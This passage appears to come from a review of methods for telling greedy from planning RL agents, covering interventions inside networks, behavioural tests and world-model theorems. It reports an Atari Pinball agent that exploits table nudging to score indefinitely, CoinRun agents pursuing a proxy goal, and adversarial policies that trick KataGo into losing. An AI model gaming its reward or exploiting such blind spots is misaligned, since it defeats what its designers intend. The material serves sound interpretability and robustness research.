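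But "never" is hard to establish, because an agent with a tiny g would switch only at some enormous prize that it had never met in training. Varying the immediate rewards gets round this. Keep the prize at 9 and raise the key's own payoff until the agent starts to take it. Then repeat the procedure with a prize of 19. The switching point is 3 − gP, which gives:

| Agent | Switching point for k, prize 9 | Switching point for k, prize 19 |
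|---|---|---|
| Greedy (g = 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Discounts heavily (g = 0.1) | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Farsighted (g = 0.9) | −5.1 | −14.1 |

Dividing the fall in the switching point by the rise in the prize gives an estimate of g. For the heavy discounter, the estimate is (2.1 − 1.1)/10 = 0.1. Near the switching point the agent is almost indifferent, so even a small weight on the later reward affects its choices. If the policy is partly random, the switching point is the payoff at which the agent takes the key half the time. With 1,000 levels per setting, the share of levels in which it takes the key has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

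Each pattern of results has a natural reading and at least one rival:

| Does the prize affect the choice? | Does the key's own payoff affect it? | Natural reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Greedy strategy | The agent can't see the prize, or never learned that keys open chests |
| Yes | Yes | Later rewards count | A learned reflex to fetch keys when a large prize is in view |
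| Yes | No | The prize works as a cue for fetching the key | The agent can't read the key's payoff |
| No | No, always the coin | Habit | The agent doesn't notice the key, or the values are unlike those in training |
| No | No, always the key | Habit, as with agent B and the door | The payoffs tried were all too high to make it refuse |

Testing most of the rival explanations requires another change to the game. Showing a large prize behind a visibly open chest can rule out a reflex, because the key is then useless and an agent that weighs consequences should leave it. To check that the agent can see the prize, an experimenter can give it a key, place it between the coin and the chest, and vary the prize around 3. If the agent takes the chest when the prize is 9 and the coin when the prize is 2, it reads the prize correctly. The values should stay within the range used in training, because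 the agent trained only with southern rewards did badly elsewhere. If the prize was always 9 in training, the trained agent never had to learn what other numbers mean, and the test requires new agents trained with varied prizes.

Failure to explore is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The measured g combines how much the agent discounts a later reward with the probability it assigns to getting that reward. If the agent hardly ever bought a key in training, or never reached the chest afterwards, its estimate of the key's value may leave out the prize. In that case its measured g is 0, even if its training objective gave later rewards nearly full weight. No test of the fixed policy's choices can distinguish this agent from one whose training objective ignored later rewards, because the two may choose identically in every level.

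Retraining can show whether the agent fails to buy keys because it lacked experience or because of how its training weighs later rewards. The researcher keeps the discount factor the same, starts some training levels with the key already in the agent's hand, and forces a purchase in others, so that the agent experiences the whole sequence. If the new agent then buys keys without being forced, the old one probably lacked experience. If it still doesn't buy them after thousands of purchases that led to a prize, the researcher should examine the discount factor and how the training method credits an early action for a later reward.

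## Checking the explanation against the agent's network

Two agents that make the same choices in every level may still arrive at them differently, and a surrogate such as CausalXRL, which models only behavior, would describe both in the same way. But researchers can record and overwrite every number inside a trained network as it plays. This lets them check whether the steps in a causal model correspond to steps in the network.

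### Reading an internal state and swapping it

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and these numbers make up the network's internal state. Probing means training a small separate model to predict something, such as the prize in a chest, from part of that state. If the probe predicts well on new game levels, the state contains the information, but the network may not use it.

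*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its middle layer computes x + y, x + y + z, and z, but its output depends only on x + y + z. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the middle layer, although that value has no effect on the output.

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the information. It needs two inputs, a base and a source:

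1. Run the network on the source and record the internal state at one location.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace the state at that location with the recorded one.
3. In the causal model, make the matching change to the variable that the location supposedly represents.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds x and y, then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, the swap replaces the partial sum 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, so the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after the swap, and agrees with the model for other pairs of inputs, the swapped location holds x + y and the network uses it. In the tiny network above, swapping x + y leaves the answer at 6.

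Real networks rarely agree with a causal model on every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely a causal model approximates a network. Geiger and colleagues concentrate on swaps that should change the output, because a location the network doesn't use would pass all the others. They tried both probes and swaps on a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Probes detected the relation between two phrases at nearly every location examined, but swaps showed that the network used it at only a few.

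### A swap that separates planning from a reflex

The same test works in the small game with the coin and the chest. Suppose every chest is clear and the key costs 1 point, while the coin and the prize vary. A planning agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the key at 0.9 × prize − 1 and compares this with the coin's value. Another agent buys the key by reflex whenever the prize is above 3.

In the base level, the coin is worth 3 and the prize 9. In the source level, they are worth 1 and 4. Both agents buy the key in both levels. For the planner, the key is worth 7.1 in the base and 2.6 in the source, more than the coin each time. Now we copy one internal state from the source into the base.

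| What the copied state holds | In the base | In the source | Action in the base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key's long-run value | 7.1 | 2.6 | coin, because 2.6 is less than 3 |
| Whether the prize is above 3 | yes | yes | key |
| The choice itself | key | key | key |
| Something the network does not use | – | – | key |

The agent doesn't take the coin in either level by itself, and only a state that holds the key's long-run value makes it do so. One such result could be an accident, since a swap can also change the agent's behavior by disrupting its network. The researcher therefore needs many pairs of levels, including some in which the planner should still buy the key after the swap.

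### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-known evidence of this kind about a strong game-playing network comes from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network takes one position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. Even without the search, it is rated above 2600 on the website Lichess.

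Each of the network's 15 layers has a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the network stores information about a future move in the state for the square where the piece will land. They tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. Each puzzle has one winning line, consisting of Leela's move, the opponent's reply, Leela's follow-up and sometimes further moves.

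For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the state of one square at one layer from the altered position into the original. In layer 10, copying the square where the follow-up move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect among the ordinary squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to take 50 per cent to about 37.

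Information about the follow-up has to reach the square of the immediate move before it can affect the choice. Leela's network passes information between squares through "attention", a set of weights that determine how much each square draws on every other. Jenner and colleagues found one place where the landing square of the immediate move often draws on the landing square of the follow-up. Setting this one weight, out of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the same group to zero had a much smaller effect.

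A probe could also predict the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random parameters, so most of the information came from what Leela had learned.

These results are hard to explain if the network evaluates each move only by its immediate effect. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions that seemed to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. The experiments also followed a single line, so they could not show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

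### When the network looks ahead and plays something else

A network can also look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a move from each layer of the same Leela network by sending that layer's state directly to the output stage. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move was a capture in the early layers and a check at layer 9. The correct move, a knight sacrifice, ranked first only at the end.

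In other puzzles, a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same basic criteria. About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent Leela played a quiet move instead of the winning one.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and found that the look-ahead still worked, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe predicted the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, removing the attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The look-ahead had raised the probability of the winning move, but not enough for the network to play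 it.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. They altered the state at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but the 71.7 per cent probably overstates its role. The same change solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and attacks, so making the network more aggressive may produce the right move even when no earlier layer had produced it.

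The training objective does not explain the mistakes either. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of the weight on average. They think such positions were too rare in training to correct a preference that usually works well.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A greedy strategy therefore does badly, and an agent that succeeds must somehow take later moves into account.

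Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in simulator of the game. Its network runs through its three layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions looked like a plan, with connected arrows leading from boxes to targets. The agent's plans became more accurate when it had to wait five steps before moving.

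To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The researchers then changed the agent's internal state to represent "never" on squares along the short route and to represent the first step of the long one. A change succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these changes with random ones of similar size.

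| Layer | Agent takes the long route (%) | Same, random change (%) | Agent pushes the box the long way (%) | Same, random change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random changes gave uneven results, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's own route. Some of them evidently worked quite often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. The evidence for the box routes in layer 3 is stronger, because random changes hardly ever worked there. The 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of only 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

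Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar agent and found that they didn't need probes. The network's state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the game board. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 "path channels", in which a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in a particular direction. Some predict moves more than ten steps ahead.

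Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared their channels with probes by using each to force the agent into a different move. For box movements, interventions using the channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time and those using the probes 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movements, the channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time and the probes 20.7 per cent. They explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, the same weakness that Geiger and colleagues demonstrated in their addition example.

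The network's connections show how it builds a plan. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

This mechanism shows how a model that predicts behavior well can misdescribe a decision. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects the box and the target sooner. Its path channels don't represent length. But an observer who saw this preference and knew that the agent loses 0.1 points per step might write an equation in which the agent compares the lengths of the routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the agent choose the longer route, which the observer's equation would not have predicted.

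### Two strategies seen from inside

In chess and Sokoban, researchers looked for a particular kind of computation, but looking inside a network can also draw attention to a strategy that nobody expected. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example from a network that played the Atari game Pinball better than people do. The researchers used a method that divides the network's output into a share for each pixel on the screen, then colored the pixels by their shares to produce a heatmap of what contributed to the decision.

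The heatmaps highlighted a few scoring switches and left out the flippers, the paddles that hit the ball. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at the games behind these heatmaps. The agent guided the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier. It then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch, which let it score indefinitely. A real pinball table would have treated the nudging as a tilt and ended play on that ball.

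The heatmaps suggested the strategy, and the recorded games confirmed it. A heatmap does not show what would happen without the flippers, but a researcher could test this by disabling them and checking whether the score stays the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test on an image classifier whose heatmaps highlighted a photographer's tag on pictures of horses. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the car a horse.

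A newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's state into parts that a person may be able to name. It is a second network that rewrites each state as a list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the original state from the list. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the total size of the numbers. Each number is called a "feature", and researchers look at the moments when it is above zero to work out what it represents.

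Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to an agent that has to infer a hidden rule. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move. One of two rules is in force, and no shape goes into the same bucket under both:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
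| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

In the games that Tan and colleagues show, the agent starts as if rule 2 were in force and switches to rule 1 if the game rejects its move. One feature became active at the start of games, when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. The game accepted about half of these moves, as expected if the agent is guessing between two equally common rules. Another feature became active when the agent correctly put squares into bucket 2 under rule 1.

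Features that were individually at least 80 per cent precise covered 78.5 per cent of the decisions involving a given shape and all of those involving a given bucket. But when at least one of a bucket's features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3 per cent of the time, because the features' false alarms added up. Tan and colleagues had also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action from its features, so some features would be expected to match actions.

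The features were examined only after the games had finished, without interventions, so the results don't show that the agent uses them. An interchange intervention could test whether it does. After the game rejects the agent's opening move, a researcher could copy in the agent's internal state from a game that accepted the same move. If that state holds the agent's current guess about the rule, the agent should continue with rule 2.

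### When any network can match any model

The most serious objection to these methods concerns how they map a network to a causal model. Information may be spread across many numbers in the network, so researchers can't swap it at a single location. They therefore often transform the network's state, swap some of the transformed numbers and then reverse the transformation. They train the transformation to make the network's outputs match the causal model's as often as possible.

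Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complex, any network can match any algorithm for its task. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
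- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The transformation can act as a codebook. Because every input produces a distinct state, a large enough codebook can identify the input from the state, work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose a state that leads to that output. The match then comes from the codebook and is not evidence of how the network normally computes.

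Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a complex transformation, even models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task, matched the proposed algorithm in 100 per cent of swaps.

One reply is to restrict the transformation, for example to linear ones that can only rotate or reflect the state. With these, the match with the algorithm improved during training roughly as the model learned the task, as we would expect if the method were detecting something in the network. But the match was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the linear transformations may also have learned part of the task. They can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter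 and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Another reply is to test the transformation on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that the complex transformation succeeded on new sentences with names it had been trained on, but failed when the names were new. The test cases therefore need to differ in kind from the training cases. In a game, a researcher might train the transformation on levels with some combinations of coin and prize and test it on others. Passing this test makes memorization less likely, but a different causal model might also pass.

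The objection applies more to some of the chess and Sokoban studies than to others. Jenner and colleagues copied whole squares without training a transformation, and Taufeeque and colleagues changed individual channels that they had labeled by inspection. Neither group had a codebook that could perform the network's computation. Bush and colleagues used trained probes, but each was linear and had only 160 parameters.

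### What a match does to a claim of greed

None of these studies examined an agent that researchers suspected of being greedy, but their methods would still apply to one. If an agent takes the coin however large the prize is, a researcher could swap its internal states between levels with different prizes and different payoffs for the key. The researcher should record the probability of buying the key as well as the action, because Leela's look-ahead affected the probability even of moves it didn't play.

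| Result inside the network | What follows for the claim that the agent is greedy |
|---|---|
| Swapping the key's own payoff changes the choice as the greedy model predicts, and swapping the prize changes nothing | The claim gains support for the levels and locations tested |
| A probe can read the prize, but swapping it changes nothing | The claim stands, because the network doesn't seem to use the information |
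| Swapping in a larger prize makes buying the key more likely, but the agent still takes the coin | The claim predicts the agent's choices but misdescribes how it makes them |
| The swaps fit neither a greedy model nor a planning model | The question stays open, because the location, the transformation or both models may be wrong |

The claim that the network does not use later rewards is easier to refute than to confirm. Finding one location where later rewards reliably influence the agent's choice would refute it. To confirm it, a researcher would have to rule out every location and every way of storing the information.

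The result of this check also affects how a designer would try to fix the agent. If the network never computes what a key leads to, it has to learn this through further training. If it does compute this but another preference outweighs it, a smaller change may be enough, as it was in many of Leela's forgotten puzzles.

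## Causal descriptions compared with direct behavioural testing

Swapping numbers inside a network requires full access to it and a good deal of expert time. It is simpler to let the agent play and watch what it does. Willig and colleagues write that a designer can use the equations in their causal description to discard the poor policy in the platform game "without the need to run possibly costly trials".

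### When equations save trials

This is true of their own agent because they already had its equations. For a trained network, someone has to produce the equations first. Willig and colleagues suggest that an expert could design the causal graph or a program could extract it from observational data, but both routes involve trials. The program needs recordings of play, possibly many. The method that adds small shifts to an agent's actions used 10 million levels for each policy. The expert needs far fewer trials but still has to check that the agent does what the equations predict.

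Trials would also be quick to run in this game. A single playthrough shows the agent running past the power-up, but somebody who has watched only one level can't tell whether the power-up just happened to be too far away. The equations show that the agent runs past it in every level. Watching 20 random levels would remove much of the doubt. If the agent fetched the power-up in at least 14 per cent of levels, the probability of seeing it do so at least once in those 20 would be at least about 95 per cent. After 20 levels without a pick-up, most designers would reject the policy.

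### A fault in one level out of 40

Random trials are less useful for a fault that seldom shows. To see how much less, we can change one number in the platform game. The agent's cost for the power-up is 1 + 0.5 × distance, which is never below the power-up's reward of 1. If we lower the constant from 1 to 0.5, the agent targets the power-up whenever

0.5 + 0.5 × distance < 1,

which means whenever the distance is below 1. We also have to assume that an agent that targets the power-up goes and gets it, then attacks the enemy. (Under the printed equations it never heads for the power-up, because the flag is worth more.)

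This agent is as greedy as the original, but in most levels it now fetches the power-up and fights the enemy. If the level generator places the player and the power-up independently and uniformly in the unit square, the probability that they are less than 1 unit apart is π − 13/6, or about 0.975. The agent therefore skips the power-up in about 2.5 per cent of levels.

The probability of seeing no skip in n random levels is 0.975ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 118. The same calculation for other faults gives:

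| Share of levels that show the fault | Random levels needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2.5% | 118 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

For rare faults, the number of levels needed is roughly 3 divided by the share of levels the fault affects. If 118 levels show no fault, the tester can therefore be fairly confident that it affects less than about 2.5 per cent of levels, but only for levels from the same generator. If a generator always put the power-up close to the player, the tester would never see this fault, however many levels they ran.

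The tester also has to notice the skip. The agent still collects the coin and reaches the flag, so nothing looks broken. Missing the power-up and the enemy loses the agent at most 10 points. This happens in 2.5 per cent of levels, so it lowers the average score by at most about a quarter of a point, and a tester who only compares averages would probably not notice it.

A tester who knows what to look for needs only one level to tell a greedy agent from one that plans ahead. With the player and the power-up in opposite corners, the distance is 1.41 and the cost is about 1.2, so the greedy agent skips the power-up. An agent that planned ahead would fetch it to win the enemy's 9 points. A tester can find this level directly from the equations, which consolidate into a one-line rule with the condition "distance < 1". A tester without equations could find it by asking whether the agent would still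 fetch the power-up if the trip cost more than the power-up itself is worth. This is a causal question, and asking it saves testing 117 levels whether or not the tester has a causal model.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers have found several well-known faults in trained agents by changing a game and watching how the agent behaves, without using equations to describe the agent. One example comes from CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored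 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The success rate obscures much of this. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent on its way to the right often runs into the coin by accident. The recordings are clearer, and one shows the agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

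Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't pursuing it, but left at least two explanations. The agent could have learned to head for the end wall or to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which supports "move right". But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had learned something different from the part that chooses the moves. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic alone would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

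Placing coins randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels made the fault much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins placed anywhere in its rightmost fifth.

In a maze game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns points only by opening chests and needs a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent put off its last reward, going out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Like the agent that fetched a key even when the door was open, it would have seemed to be planning patiently to anyone who saw only the training levels.

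### Worse play in easier games

An agent may score lower on a changed game simply because the game is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) by making Atari games easier. Their software, HackAtari, edits a game's memory while the game runs and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. One variation stops all the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a motorway. Another removes the monkeys and coconuts that kill the player in Kangaroo.

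One study compared several kinds of trained agents with human players on 15 games, each with one variation. At least eight people played each game, practising for 10 to 15 minutes before playing the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. Average human scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation has a different maze. Of the agents that learned from pixels, the most robust was one trained with a method called IMPALA, which lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. The other pixel-based agents lost even more. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels coped well with colour changes but did badly after most gameplay changes.

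A drop in performance is easiest to explain in Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height indicates the height of the ball. Trained agents use this cue, and they play worse when the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball is coming towards them. Maps of which pixels mattered to the agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be attending to all the right things.

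Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts throughout. The evidence is good in Pong, because the change removes one suspected cue. In Freeway, an agent that had never seen a stationary car might fail because the screen is unfamiliar, and making the game easier doesn't rule that out. The comparison with humans also slightly favours the humans, who played the variation last, when they had the most practice, although some may have been tired. The tests show convincingly that these agents' skills are narrow, but not why in every game.

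### Opponents that search for weaknesses

In an adversarial test, a program searches for the change, whereas a person had to think of it in the tests described so far. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. Amateurs can beat this opponent, but it had learned to lead KataGo into a specific blunder. In the main version, known as the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a ring and KataGo fails to detect that the opponent is about to capture them. Human experts can learn the attack and use it to beat KataGo.

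Ordinary testing had not revealed this fault. KataGo had excellent results against strong players, who don't normally play like this. The fault was extremely rare in normal games, like the one-in-a-million fault in the table above, but an opponent who knew about it could trigger it almost every time.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. For the third, they built a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. New attackers beat all three. The table gives results for the first two defences, with the amount of search KataGo did for each move. About 64 search steps are enough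 for superhuman play.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins (%) | KataGo's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 91 | 512 |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56 | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round's attacker | 42 | 65,536 |
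| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from an attacker trained separately | 81 | 512 |

The attacks took much less computing power than the defences. The separately trained attacker in the last row used less than 5 per cent of what had gone into the defender. That defender could beat all eight attackers from the earlier rounds, so a tester who had only those eight would have concluded that the problem was solved.

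An adversarial test finds a fault without any hypothesis, but it doesn't explain why the program lost. To look for the reason, Tseng and colleagues had to replace the program's usual type of network with a vision transformer. The new version also lost to cyclic attacks, which suggests that the usual type of network isn't to blame. They now suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions these attacks create.

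The search doesn't always require training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for game situations in which a policy does badly. In the altered platform game, a similar search could move the player and the power-up around to find the layout with the largest gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. That layout would probably have the player far from the power-up. However, the search would need a good model of the game to determine the best possible score.

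### Greedy choices in language-model agents

Some behavioural tests check for greed directly, often with a bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly picks one of several buttons with unknown average payouts. A greedy player always picks the button with the best results so far and may never find out that another is better. This is the same fault as skipping the power-up, except that here the player fails to collect information. Trying an unfamiliar button may yield little now, but what the player learns can improve its later choices.

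*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports such tests on language models. The researchers classified each choice as "frequent" (the button that appeared most often in the history so far), "greedy" (the button with the highest reward among those already tried) or "other". These categories help distinguish copying the history from seeking reward, since either habit can lead a player to keep pressing one button. Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model, had largely stopped copying the history but was heavily greedy. The researchers also asked it to write out a standard method for balancing exploration against reward, calculate the numbers the method requires, and act on them. The paper describes a gap between knowing and doing, in which a model works out which action to take and then takes a different one. This resembles the chess network that found the winning move in a middle layer but played another.

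Training agents on bandit problems doesn't necessarily make them less greedy. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained agents abandoned the best button for good more often than the model they started from did. Within a single game, they tended to pick the best button either almost always or hardly ever. An average over many games would hide this, because a few very bad games among many good ones can still produce a decent average.

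An earlier paper, *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), shows that the choice of test can make results hard to interpret. The researchers gave models sets of 50 prepared histories and asked only for the next choice. The answers depended so heavily on where the histories came from that the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were too greedy or too random, even though the models clearly differed from standard algorithms over whole games. On an easy bandit problem, GPT-4 mostly played greedily and did well, because greedy play works when the payouts are not very noisy. These models are several generations old, so the findings may not hold for current ones, but testing single choices raises the same difficulty as testing with a single chest.

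### How much of a causal model behaviour contains

The tests above vary one or two things at a time. With enough variation, an agent's behaviour can reveal a causal model of its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for agents that do well under many changes to their environment and know which change is in force. The changes include setting a variable to a value, shifting it, and random mixtures of such interventions. If the agent makes the best decision under every change, then for almost all tasks its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the outcome.

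The proof works by finding the mixture of levels at which the best decision changes. In this version of the small game with the coin and the chest, the chest is hidden until the agent has chosen. A tester knows the payoffs but not the probability p that an ordinary level has a clear chest. The tester announces that a share w of levels will have their guards removed and the rest will be ordinary, so the probability of a clear chest is w + (1 − w)p. The key brings 8 points at a clear chest and −1 at a guarded one, so a perfect agent prefers it to the coin's 3 points when this probability exceeds 4/9.

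The tester raises w from zero until the agent switches from the coin to the key. If the switch comes at w = 0.306, then 0.306 + 0.694p = 4/9, so p is 0.2. The tester has worked out how often guards appear without looking at a single chest. (If the agent takes the key even at w = 0, the tester adds guards instead of removing them.)

Richens and Everitt show that when an agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, as real agents' decisions are, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from it. Their assumption that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment is a bigger obstacle for games, because it excludes nearly every game in which the agent moves around. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result without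 this assumption.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals but not its environment. Their agent takes a goal as an input, sees the full state of the environment and can reach any state from any other. Some goals are effectively bets. For example, if a lever opens a door with an unknown probability P, the goal might be to predict with the first move whether the door will open "at most k" or "more than k" times in 100 pulls, then pull the lever 100 times and be right. If P is 0.3, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 upwards. The switch at 30 shows that P is about 0.3.

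Their theorem covers agents that can pursue goals with up to n steps and whose success rate on each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in each recovered probability P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Researchers can therefore recover a more accurate model from an agent that can handle longer goals, even if the agent often fails. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

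*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that do well only on average and for policies that involve chance. It also covers agents that see only part of their environment, which must remember whatever they need to make the predictions that the goals test. An agent's behaviour still can't answer questions about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a lever and a button each open a door half the time. An agent could win every bet about either one whether they work on the same occasions or on opposite ones, so its bets can't show whether the button would have worked when the lever failed.

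These theorems make the contrast between the two approaches less sharp, because sufficiently broad behavioural testing yields a causal model as a by-product. But they are of limited use for diagnosing greed:

- They assume that the agent does well under the changed conditions. The CoinRun agent and the Atari agents did badly, so the theorems promise nothing about them.
- Richens and colleagues prove that an agent may be perfect at goals that concern only the very next state and still reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. The less an agent looks ahead, the less its choices need to contain.
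- The recovered model describes the environment. Richens and colleagues stress that their proof doesn't show whether the agent uses it, for example to plan. Someone who studies a game usually knows its rules already and wants to know the agent's strategy.

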